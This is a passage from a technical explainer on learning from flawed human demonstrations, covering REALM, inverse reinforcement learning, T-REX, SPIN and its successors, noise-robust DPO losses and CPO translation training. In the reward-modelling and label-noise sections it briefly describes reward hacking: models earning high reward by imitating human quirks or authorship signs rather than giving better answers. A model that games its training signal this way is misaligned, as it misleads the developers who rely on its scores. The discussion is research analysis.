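When the model assigns every label the same probability, the weight equals the annotator's skill. In the last row, a reliable annotator gives a label that has very low probability under the model, and the weight falls to 0.26. This protects the model from occasional mistakes by good annotators, but when the model is confidently wrong, it also reduces the weight of corrections from the annotators best able to provide them.

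Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on the four crowdsourced datasets in which they had measured annotator agreement. They fine-tuned Flan-T5 models with 250 million and 780 million parameters, using either one label per item or all available labels. On the three datasets whose annotators varied in quality, REALM did best in all 12 configurations, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. On the fourth, whose trained raters were of similar quality, it made almost no difference.

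REALM's average advantage was about 4.2 points with one label per item and 1.6 with several. With several labels, Dawid and Skene's method could also identify unreliable annotators. On WikiAttack, for example, the smaller model reached 84.6% with ordinary SFT, 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 93.5% with REALM, compared with 96.3% when trained on the correct labels. Majority voting helped very little there and made results worse on WikiToxicity. But the researchers had deliberately combined the best and worst annotators in each dataset, so the gains would probably be smaller with a typical group.

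In tests with simulated annotators on five multiple-choice datasets, REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. Some of the largest gains arose because the simulation, oddly, included annotators who did worse than chance. In one test on PIQA, which has two options per question, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two others were right 10% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so those two were reliably choosing the wrong option, and about 63% of all the labels were wrong. Ordinary SFT learned to choose the wrong option and scored 26.3%, while REALM scored 76.5%.

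REALM can only ignore those two annotators, because the lowest skill it allows is random guessing. A method that reversed their labels could have learned from them. Dawid and Skene's method can represent a reversed annotator, but that flexibility is risky when the majority is wrong. In a similar four-option test on OBQA, a science dataset, it scored 19.4%, compared with 44.9% for ordinary SFT and 56.6% for REALM. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the failure to the unreliable majority, which pulled the method's estimates towards a false consensus.

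REALM would also be vulnerable to a false consensus among annotators. If most of them shared a misconception, the model would tend to learn it and then give low skill estimates to the few who disagreed. The simulations included annotators who made predictable mistakes, but each annotator had a different pattern of mistakes.

REALM also works only with a fixed set of labels. The term (1 − β_i)/K describes someone choosing at random from K options. It has no obvious equivalent for someone writing an essay badly, because bad essays are usually fluent and on topic, not random text. REALM is therefore useful for classification and multiple-choice data, but it doesn't yet apply to most of the written demonstrations used to train assistants. The method also assigns each annotator one skill level per task, although a person may be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others.

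### Inferring the goal behind the answers

A model might learn what people were trying to do even if they failed. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that earns more of that reward than the demonstrators did.

The inference needs a theory of how rewards lead to behaviour. The usual choice is a noisily rational demonstrator, also called Boltzmann-rational, who makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often:

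π_H(y|x) ∝ exp( β r(x, y) )

In this formula, β measures how consistently the person chooses well. At β = 0 every answer is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always gives the best one. For tasks with many steps, the expected total reward after an action replaces r.

In the example of the late assignment, the apology has a reward of 1, the invented illness 0.4 and the brush-off 0. A noisily rational demonstrator with β = 3.66 writes them 88%, 10% and 2% of the time. An observer can use such frequencies to infer the rewards. If people write the apology nine times as often as the invented illness, its reward must be higher by log(9)/β. The observer may not know β, but the order of the answers is the same for any positive value. A model that maximises the inferred reward always writes the apology, even though there may be no demonstrator who did so every time.

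On a single prompt, maximising the inferred reward is the same as taking an imitator's most probable answer, so it also fails wherever most demonstrators are wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage when the inferred reward generalises to situations the demonstrators handled badly or never saw. In a video game, for example, a model that infers a reward for progress can try to go further than any demonstrator did.

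### Learning from ranked failures

Standard inverse reinforcement learning has trouble doing better than the demonstrator because it infers a reward that makes the demonstrations seem close to optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, added a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations were better than others, even if all of them were poor.

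A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of an attempt, and the sum R̂(τ) is the predicted total for attempt τ. For a worse attempt τ_i and a better one τ_j, the loss is

L = −log[ exp(R̂(τ_j)) / ( exp(R̂(τ_i)) + exp(R̂(τ_j)) ) ]

which is small when the better attempt has the higher total. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration optimal, but it cannot explain a ranking. T-REX compares thousands of pairs of short clips, so a few demonstrations provide a lot of training data. A reinforcement learning agent then practises the task using the learned reward.

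Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents for each of eight Atari games, ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, and hid the score from the reward network.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
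| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four of them. In Hero it scored nothing, probably because the learned reward extrapolated badly. In Pong it learned to favor longer games, which ended with close scores. Its huge score in Q*bert was partly luck, because the learned reward was also a poor guide to the true score there, but the agent happened to find a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations contained. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the method inferred the right goal.

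People's rankings are less reliable than true scores. Crowd workers watched pairs of these demonstrations, and their rankings were correct for 63% to 88% of pairs, even after the researchers combined six votes per pair and dropped ties. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues used demonstrations by novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX significantly outperformed the best human attempt in three of five games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

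In a simulated walking task, Brown and colleagues dropped the explicit ranking and assumed that a learner's later attempts were better than earlier ones. This worked about as well in most of their tests. A company might similarly have several drafts of a document, with the later ones usually better. T-REX assumes that someone can tell which of the demonstrators' attempts is better, rather than that the demonstrators are optimal, so it is closely related to the preference methods now used for language models.

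### Rewards from fine-tuning data

Most fine-tuning datasets have one answer per prompt and no ranking. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, learned a reward from such data anyway. They look for the reward r that makes the demonstrations most probable under the policy

π_r(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

which is the solution to the objective behind DPO. In their example, the starting model gives three answers equal probability and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward can be at most 1 and β = 0.5, the reward-based method gives it about 79% and divides the rest equally between the other two. The model therefore keeps more of what it knew before, which is useful when a demonstration may be wrong.

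Each update raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers that of an answer generated by the current model, much as SPIN does. Li and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model already trained with SFT. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 59.48% to 61.03%, but SPIN reached 61.02%. With the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average was 37.27% after SFT, 37.35% with SPIN, and 37.69% with the best version of the new method. These gains are small, and some of the schedules they tried for generating new answers did worse than SPIN.

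The method also depends on the assumption that demonstrations are samples from the ideal policy, though it might seem to avoid it. If the reward function can take any form, the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable is the one for which π_r equals π_H, so the method imitates the demonstrators. Any improvement over them must come from limits on the reward function or from how it generalises.

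Li and colleagues report one sign that reward-based methods generalise usefully. They trained models on only the preferred answers from a dataset of preference pairs, then compared the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected answers on new prompts. Models trained with the reward-based methods gave higher probabilities to the preferred answers, while those trained with SFT gave higher probabilities to the rejected ones.

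A reward learned from demonstrations may also measure the wrong thing. Sun and van der Schaar consider a classifier that learns to tell human demonstrations from the model's answers. If D is the probability it gives to an answer being human, the resulting reward at the optimum is

log D(y|x) − log( 1 − D(y|x) ) = log( π_H(y|x) / π_θ(y|x) )

Naive reward modelling on demonstrations scores an answer by how typical it is of people compared with the model. If people make more spelling mistakes than the model, a spelling mistake raises the reward. Sun and van der Schaar warn that this can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward without giving better answers.

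*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extracts rewards from demonstrations and optimises whole sequences instead of the probabilities of individual tokens. *RLSR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward based on supervised data outperforms supervised fine-tuning at following instructions.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

Better algorithms and more data cannot remove the need for assumptions about how people err. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by modelling a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns R into behaviour, so the person's policy is p(R). For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

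A less trivial example has the same consequence. Suppose a student always writes the apology, which has the highest reward under r. Two explanations fit:

- The student wants r and always picks the answer with the highest r.
- The student wants −r and always picks the answer with the lowest −r.

The second student wants the opposite of what the first wants, but always chooses the response that serves that goal worst. A model that tried to help the second student would write the brush-off. Both explanations predict the same response to every prompt, so no amount of observation can show which is right.

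Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, does not help here. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so a computer program describing one is almost as short as a program describing the other. Another very simple explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and is perfectly rational. This is the assumption behind imitation, that π_H is already π*.

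The true explanation is probably much more complicated than any of these, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about complexity as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. If they are right, a preference for simple explanations favours the wrong ones.

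People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these "normative assumptions" from observing behaviour. Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the observer must assume that it is mostly honest and well informed.

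### How much has to be assumed

The necessary assumptions may be fairly modest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later, but one who knows that people usually underestimate how long things take can easily choose between these explanations.

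Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the observer knows the person's true goal in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves with some randomness.

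A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. The table gives the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum, averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

| What the method assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
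| The goals are known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Nothing about rationality | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Starting the network from an optimal planner and letting it adapt raised the result from 2.6% to 86.4%. Assuming that demonstrators are optimal worked badly mainly because of noise. It worked about as well as the learned planners for the demonstrators without noise, but the result was only 8.5% for a demonstrator whose only flaw was noise.

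Learning the planner gave worse results when the demonstrator really was optimal. The two learned planners earned about 87%, while an exact calculation that assumed optimality earned 98.1%. The exact calculation also earned at least 96% for four of the five noise-free demonstrators with biases, so a slightly wrong theory of human planning was often better than a neural network's approximation. But the exact calculation earned less than 10% for two of the noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues recommend building in some knowledge of human biases and learning the rest from data.

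The experiments used tiny tasks and involved no real people. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they make a strong assumption, that people plan in the same way across tasks. A developer could apply the idea to language models by studying how people go wrong on questions with checkable answers, then using the results to correct their answers to other questions. That would work only if people made similar mistakes on both kinds of question, and someone who makes mistakes in algebra may give bad medical advice for different reasons.

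A bias can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards on either side of it. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. But an observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person could conclude that the reward was worth the danger.

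## Contrastive training that always ranks the human answer first

A developer who has only demonstrations can turn them into preference pairs by labelling the human's answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. This takes little work because nobody has to compare the two answers. Training on these pairs works well while the demonstrators are clearly better than the model, but it makes the model worse on prompts where the model already outperforms them.

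### How SPIN works

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT and reuses the same dataset:

1. The current model, π_t, writes an answer y′ to each prompt x.
2. The developer pairs y′ with the demonstration y for that prompt, and labels y chosen and y′ rejected.
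3. Training on these pairs produces a new model, π_next.
4. The new model replaces π_t, and the process starts again.

The loss in the third step is

L_SPIN(θ) = −E[ log σ( λ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − λ log( π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) ) ]

This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β, except that SPIN measures change from the previous round's model instead of a fixed starting model. Chen and colleagues describe the process as a game between two copies of the model, in which one generates answers and the other learns to tell them from human answers. The game ends when the two kinds of answer are indistinguishable.

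### Where the training ends up

Take any two answers, a and b, to the same prompt. Training sometimes sees a as the demonstration and b as the model's answer, which happens with probability π_H(a)π_t(b). It sees them the other way round with probability π_H(b)π_t(a). If d is the scaled gap inside σ when a is the chosen answer, the two cases together contribute

π_H(a)π_t(b) log(1 + e^(−d)) + π_H(b)π_t(a) log(1 + e^d)

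to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gap:

d = log( π_H(a) / π_t(a) ) − log( π_H(b) / π_t(b) )

By definition, d is also λ log( π_next(a) / π_t(a) ) minus the same expression for b. The two formulas agree for every pair of answers only if λ log( π_next(y) / π_t(y) ) equals log( π_H(y) / π_t(y) ) plus a constant. Dividing by λ and removing the logarithms gives the update:

π_next(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) ( π_H(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

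Chen and colleagues prove this for a model that can represent the result and is trained to the exact minimum. The model stops changing only when π_H/π_t is the same for every answer. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, so π_t = π_H. SPIN therefore has the same target policy as SFT, and the calculation doesn't use the reward.

Suppose a question has two common answers, a correct one and a popular misconception. People give the correct answer 30% of the time, and the model gives it 60% of the time. With λ = 1, one round of SPIN lowers the model's rate to 30%. With λ = 2, the first round moves the model halfway to the human rate in log-odds, to about 44.5%, and the next two rounds lower it to 37.0% and 33.4%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the misconception earns 0, the model's expected reward on this question eventually falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

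If the model had started at 20%, a round with λ = 2 would have raised it to 24.7%. SPIN raises accuracy on this question when the model is worse than its demonstrators and lowers it when the model is better, even if the demonstrators are usually right. A model that is correct 90% of the time will fall to 70% if its demonstrators are correct 70% of the time.

The formula predicts the direction of training better than its size. With two possible answers, each round multiplies the difference in log-odds between the model and the demonstrators by 1 − 1/λ. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in every round but the last, which gives a factor of −9. Exact minimisation would then overshoot, taking the probability of the correct answer in the example from 60% to about 0.0005% and, in the next round, to almost 100%. Real training stops long before the exact minimum. In the last round, they raised λ to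 5, which makes the steps much smaller.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from that set. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks and the individual scores on three of them, including MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects.

| Training after SFT | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
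|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, 1 round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, 2 rounds | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, 3 rounds | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, 4 rounds | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

SPIN raised the average score by five points using data on which more SFT brought no further improvement. It also beat DPO, which needed new answers and GPT-4's judgements of them. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three rounds. The gains shrank with each round, as expected if the model is approaching a fixed target.

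These results provide little evidence about flawed human answers, because people did not write the answers. Chen and colleagues call the data "human-annotated", but they also state that UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs. The demonstrator was therefore a commercial chat model, presumably much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model being trained, so ranking its answers first was probably right for most pairs.

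Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and suggest changing the target during training to get past it. The problem is worse than a ceiling, because SPIN's update also pulls a model that is already better than its demonstrators back down.

### Learning one person's style

The assumption that the human answer is best is easier to defend when the goal is to write like a particular person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method for this that needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It begins with a short round of SFT, then ranks the demonstrations above everything the model writes, and each version's answers above those of earlier versions. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the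 current model's answer, 20% compare one with an older model's answer, and 10% compare answers from two versions of the model. Since the model can write any number of answers, a few demonstrations yield thousands of pairs.

On emails, blog posts and articles by particular authors, DITTO's win rate with Mistral-7B averaged 11 percentage points higher than SFT's and 20.2 points higher than SPIN's. In a study where 16 people supplied demonstrations by editing emails that GPT-4 had drafted, DITTO beat SFT by 12 points and the participants' own prompts by 27.9 points.

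Shaikh and colleagues define the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward, but also give a condition under which DITTO is guaranteed to do better than the demonstrator. These claims are hard to reconcile, because no policy can beat the one with the highest expected reward, although it can beat an unlucky sample of that policy's answers. For the objective they use, the condition is also algebraically equivalent to saying that the model earns more reward than the demonstrations, so it gives no independent reason to expect that result. If a model can in fact beat the demonstrator, the ranking used to build the training pairs is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

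Ranking the human answer first is not always right, even for personal style. A method that always did so would have badly served the freelance writer who preferred a model's news summaries more often than not.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The SPIN loss depends only on how much the demonstration's probability changes relative to that of the model's own answer, so it can fall while both become less probable. For example, it falls if training halves the probability of the demonstration and divides that of the model's own answer by ten. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has checked.

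Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, found that this happens in practice. During SPIN training, demonstrations became less probable than they had been at the start, although the gap kept growing. Their alternative, GSIL, treats the problem as two separate classifications:

L_GSIL(θ) = −E_H[ log σ( f(y) ) ] − E_t[ log( 1 − σ( f(y′) ) ) ]

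with f(y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) + γ. E_H averages over demonstrations and E_t over the current model's answers. The constant γ gives demonstrations extra weight. The first term falls only if the demonstration becomes more probable, whatever happens to the model's own answer.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, GSIL scored 31.84 on GSM8K, compared with 28.63 for SPIN and 28.13 for SFT. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, GSIL scored 36.58, SPIN 31.70 and SFT 26.82. Xiao and colleagues think the difference is largest in mathematics and code because the demonstrations there are very likely to be correct, so lowering their probability does more harm.

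GSIL has the same target as SPIN, π_H, and aims to reach it by minimising KL(π_θ || π_H). Xiao and colleagues chose this direction because a model that cannot match π_H exactly will then concentrate on the demonstrators' most common answers instead of covering all of them. This helps if bad answers are rare, but it strengthens any mistake that most people make.

In one of their experiments, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the answers that people had preferred in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 then judged the model's answers better than those preferred answers about 60% of the time. If GPT-4 is right, another round of training would label the worse answer as chosen in most pairs.

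### More stable versions, same target

SPIN's scores often peak after a few rounds and then fall. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study this, in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*. They noticed that SPIN's official code, unlike the published algorithm, draws the rejected answers equally from the two previous models. Their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model confirmed that this mixture is needed. They also pulled the model towards π_base, the model before any SPIN training, by replacing π_t in the two ratios with a reference proportional to π_t^α π_base^(1−α).

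This pull toward the base model changes the fixed point. If the previous model alone writes the rejected answers, the same derivation shows that it is proportional to π_base^w π_H^(1−w), with w = (1 − α)/(1 − α + 1/λ). With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the model that started at 60% settles at about 39% instead of 30%, so it keeps a little of its advantage over the demonstrators. Alami and colleagues added the pull for stability, to preserve desirable features of the base model, rather than because they doubted the demonstrations.

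Papers on three later methods report better and steadier results. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes SPIN's instability to its use of gaps. When the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero whatever the model's weights are, so the pair provides no training signal. Two different answers still provide a signal, however, even if they come from the same distribution, and SPIN's small λ may be another cause of the instability. SPACE classifies demonstrations and model answers separately, much as GSIL does, and the paper proves that training converges to the demonstrators' distribution and then stays there.

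*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a third answer to each pair, written by the original model. Its method, T-SPIN, trains the model to prefer the demonstration to its current answer, and its current answer to the original one. T-SPIN also drops the comparison with the previous model, because under SPIN almost half of the examples had a higher reward but a lower probability of being generated.

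*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TPAW, the most recent of the three methods. TPAW keeps the three latest versions of the model, uses answers from all of them as rejected answers, and measures change from each. When a demonstration is no more probable than under one of these earlier versions, TPAW multiplies the demonstration's score by six, so training pushes harder to raise its probability.

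Each study used its own set of benchmarks, so the average scores are comparable only within a row.

| New method | Model | Before | SPIN, best round | SPIN, last round | New method, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 | 52.43 |
| T-SPIN | Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 41.14 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| TPAW | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.93 | 64.88 | 64.88 | 65.77 |

Much of the gain comes from a few benchmarks. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, SPACE raised Mistral's score from 23.63 to 35.90, and T-SPIN raised Zephyr's from 2.76 to 31.08. T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations also slightly outperformed SFT with 200,000, which scored 42.01.

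None of these methods checks whether the demonstration is better than the response ranked below it. The SPACE and T-SPIN papers mention that the target might shift over time, which is a different problem. The TPAW paper comes closest, listing as a limitation that the method's performance is "inherently bounded by the quality of the SFT datasets". The main experiments in all three papers used UltraChat200k, so the demonstrations again came from an OpenAI chat model.

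On a prompt where the demonstrators are worse than the model, the improvements could do extra damage. Exactly minimising the SPACE loss would take the model in the two-answer example from 60% to 30% in one round and keep it there. T-SPIN's second comparison assumes that each round improves the model, so if a round has made it worse, training teaches it to prefer its newer, worse answers to its original ones. TPAW's extra weight applies when the model moves away from a demonstration, which is what it should do if the demonstration is wrong.

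### The human answer as a noisy label

"The human answer is better" is a label like any other, and some of the time it is wrong. Let ε be the share of pairs in which the human answer is actually the worse one, and let m be the margin by which the model favours the better answer, measured as the gap inside σ. If the model has the same margin on every pair, its average DPO loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

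which is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is

m = log( (1 − ε) / ε )

With perfect labels, the best margin is infinite. At ε = 0.1 it is 2.2, so a modest share of wrong labels weakens the model's preference for the better answer without reversing it. At ε = 0.5 the margin is zero, and the model learns nothing about quality. Above 0.5 it is negative (−0.85 at ε = 0.7, for example), and training teaches the model to favour the worse answer.

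The two-answer question gives the same result as SPIN's update. The person is right and the model wrong in 12% of pairs (0.3 × 0.4), the model is right and the person wrong in 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and both give the same kind of answer in the other 46%. Among the pairs that differ, the human-first label is therefore wrong 78% of the time, and the best margin is −1.25. With λ = 1, the log-odds of the correct answer fall by 1.25, which lowers the model's probability of giving it from 60% to 30%.

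The FLORES-200 translations are a real example. If the KIWI-XXL metric is accurate for them, ALMA-13B beats the human translations into English 73% of the time, so the best margin for human-first training is −1.0. Out of English, which is the fairer test of human translators, ALMA-13B wins 42% of the time and the best margin is only 0.3. If GPT-4 were the model in training, that margin would be almost zero.

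The formula assumes that the model can detect only which answer is better. But the model can also detect signs of who wrote each answer, and in human-first data those signs predict the label perfectly. A model that learns to favour human-looking text can match every label, including the wrong ones, so its loss falls towards zero without revealing the problem. This is a form of the reward hacking that Sun and van der Schaar warned about.

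One of Chen and colleagues' examples may show a milder version of this. They asked how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compared with that of its neighbours. The demonstration contained a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data and a suggestion to check official sources. After three rounds of SPIN, the model's answer opened with almost the same disclaimer but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 PwC report. A single example can't show how common this is, and in another, about commuting in Southampton, SPIN removed some dubious percentages from the model's answer.

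### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If some labels are wrong at random, a developer can change the loss to allow for it. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, where m is now the margin in favour of the answer labelled chosen. The label-smoothed version, also called conservative DPO, is

L_smooth(m) = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. The loss on a pair is lowest when its margin m equals log((1 − ε)/ε), so with ε = 0.1 training stops pushing the pair apart once the margin reaches 2.2. This keeps the model from becoming extremely confident about a wrong label, but it does not undo the effect of wrong labels. If 10% of them really are wrong and the developer also smooths by 10%, the effective error rate is 18% and the margin that minimizes the loss falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

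The second version, called robust DPO, corrects for the errors:

L_robust(m) = [ (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, average it over the noise. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the loss is L_robust(m), and with probability ε it is wrong and the loss is L_robust(−m). The terms in L(−m) cancel, and what remains is

[ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m)

which is the loss with perfect labels. On average, then, training behaves as though no label were wrong.

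At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero and the loss is undefined. No other formula could fix this, because a label that is wrong half the time carries no information about which answer is better. When ε is close to 0.5, small accidents in the data have a large effect on the loss because the weights are large. The weights on L(m) and L(−m) are 1.125 and −0.125 at ε = 0.1, but 5.5 and −4.5 at ε = 0.45. The loss also has no lower limit, because a model that memorises individual pairs can keep increasing their margins, which makes the negative term lower the loss indefinitely.

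Above 0.5 the formula works again, by effectively reversing the labels. But a developer who knew that the human answer was usually worse would have no reason to label it the chosen answer.

Both losses require an estimate of ε. A bounded loss avoids this. If L_b(m) = σ(−m), then L_b(m) + L_b(−m) = 1, and the average loss with noisy labels is

(1 − ε) L_b(m) + ε L_b(−m) = ε + (1 − 2ε) L_b(m)

For any label error rate ε below 0.5, the policy that minimises the bounded loss also minimises the loss with perfect labels, so the developer does not need to know the error rate. However, the model learns slowly from the pairs it gets most wrong. At m = −5, the gradient with respect to m has a magnitude of 0.99 for the ordinary DPO loss but less than 0.01 for the bounded loss.

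All three calculations assume that each label is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of the prompt and the answers. Human-first labels break this assumption because they are wrong mostly on prompts where people do badly, and their errors always favour the human answer. An average error rate of 20% could mean 5% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, and no single value of ε corrects both. Changing the loss also cannot remove the signs of authorship from the answers. A developer needs information about which answer is better, such as a score for each one.

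### Choosing the winner by score

Xu and colleagues built preference data for translation from three candidates for each FLORES-200 sentence: the human reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's. They averaged each candidate's scores on two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. They then labelled the highest-scoring candidate chosen and the lowest rejected, regardless of who had written them, and discarded the third. Human references made up only 17% to 27% of the resulting preference data, depending on the language.

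Their training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), uses the loss

L_CPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ] − E[ log π_θ(y_w|x) ]

The first term is DPO without the starting model, π_ref. Xu and colleagues replace π_ref with a uniform distribution, which cancels out because it gives both answers the same probability. This saves the memory and time needed to run a second model. The second term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. It prevents that answer from losing probability along with the rejected one, as Xiao and colleagues found happens in SPIN.

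They trained ALMA-13B on about 22,000 pairs and tested it on sentences from the WMT competitions. Training updated only a small set of added weights, equal in number to 0.1% of the model's parameters. The table compares CPO with SFT on the preferred translation in each pair and with DPO on the same pairs.

| System | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
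| Human reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| ALMA with SFT on winners | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| ALMA with DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| ALMA with CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

With CPO, a 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4 on translations out of English and came close to it on translations into English. Better labels alone don't explain this, since SFT on the same winners improved only translations into English, and DPO slightly lowered every score. Removing either term from the CPO loss made the results worse, and adding the SFT term to DPO improved its results considerably. DPO may therefore have failed here largely because the winning translations lost probability.

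The quality of the losing translation also mattered. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the winner that had words randomly deleted or swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. A competent translation with a real weakness probably teaches the model more than an obviously broken one.

CPO changes the labels and also replaces the human demonstration as the SFT target with the best-scoring of three candidates, so the model no longer imitates a poor reference when another candidate scores higher. But CPO still treats the best-scoring candidate as a sample from the ideal policy. If all three candidates share a mistake, or if the metrics score a bad translation highest, the model learns to reproduce it.

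This makes the choice of metric crucial. Xu and colleagues used the same two metrics to select the winners and to evaluate the trained model, so higher scores could mean better translations or just translations that suit the metrics. They first tested this by selecting winners with one metric at a time. When they used KIWI-XXL alone, the XCOMET score for translation into English still rose from 86.74 to 88.82, almost as much as when they selected with XCOMET. The two metrics belong to the same family and may share biases, but scores also improved on BLEURT, which is outside that family.

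They also argue that if it were easy to raise the metric scores without improving the translations, SFT and DPO would have done so with the same data. This is less convincing, because a more effective training method may be better at exploiting a metric's biases as well as at learning real quality.

The best evidence comes from bilingual raters, who scored the Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6 without knowing which model had produced them. The average rose from 4.86 before CPO to 5.16 after. They rated the new translation higher for 37.5% of sentences and lower for 22.2%, with ties on the rest. So the improvement is real, at least for Chinese into English, although each sentence had only one rater. But the gains in KIWI-XXL were more than three times as large for translations out of English as for translations into it, and no human raters checked the translations out of English.

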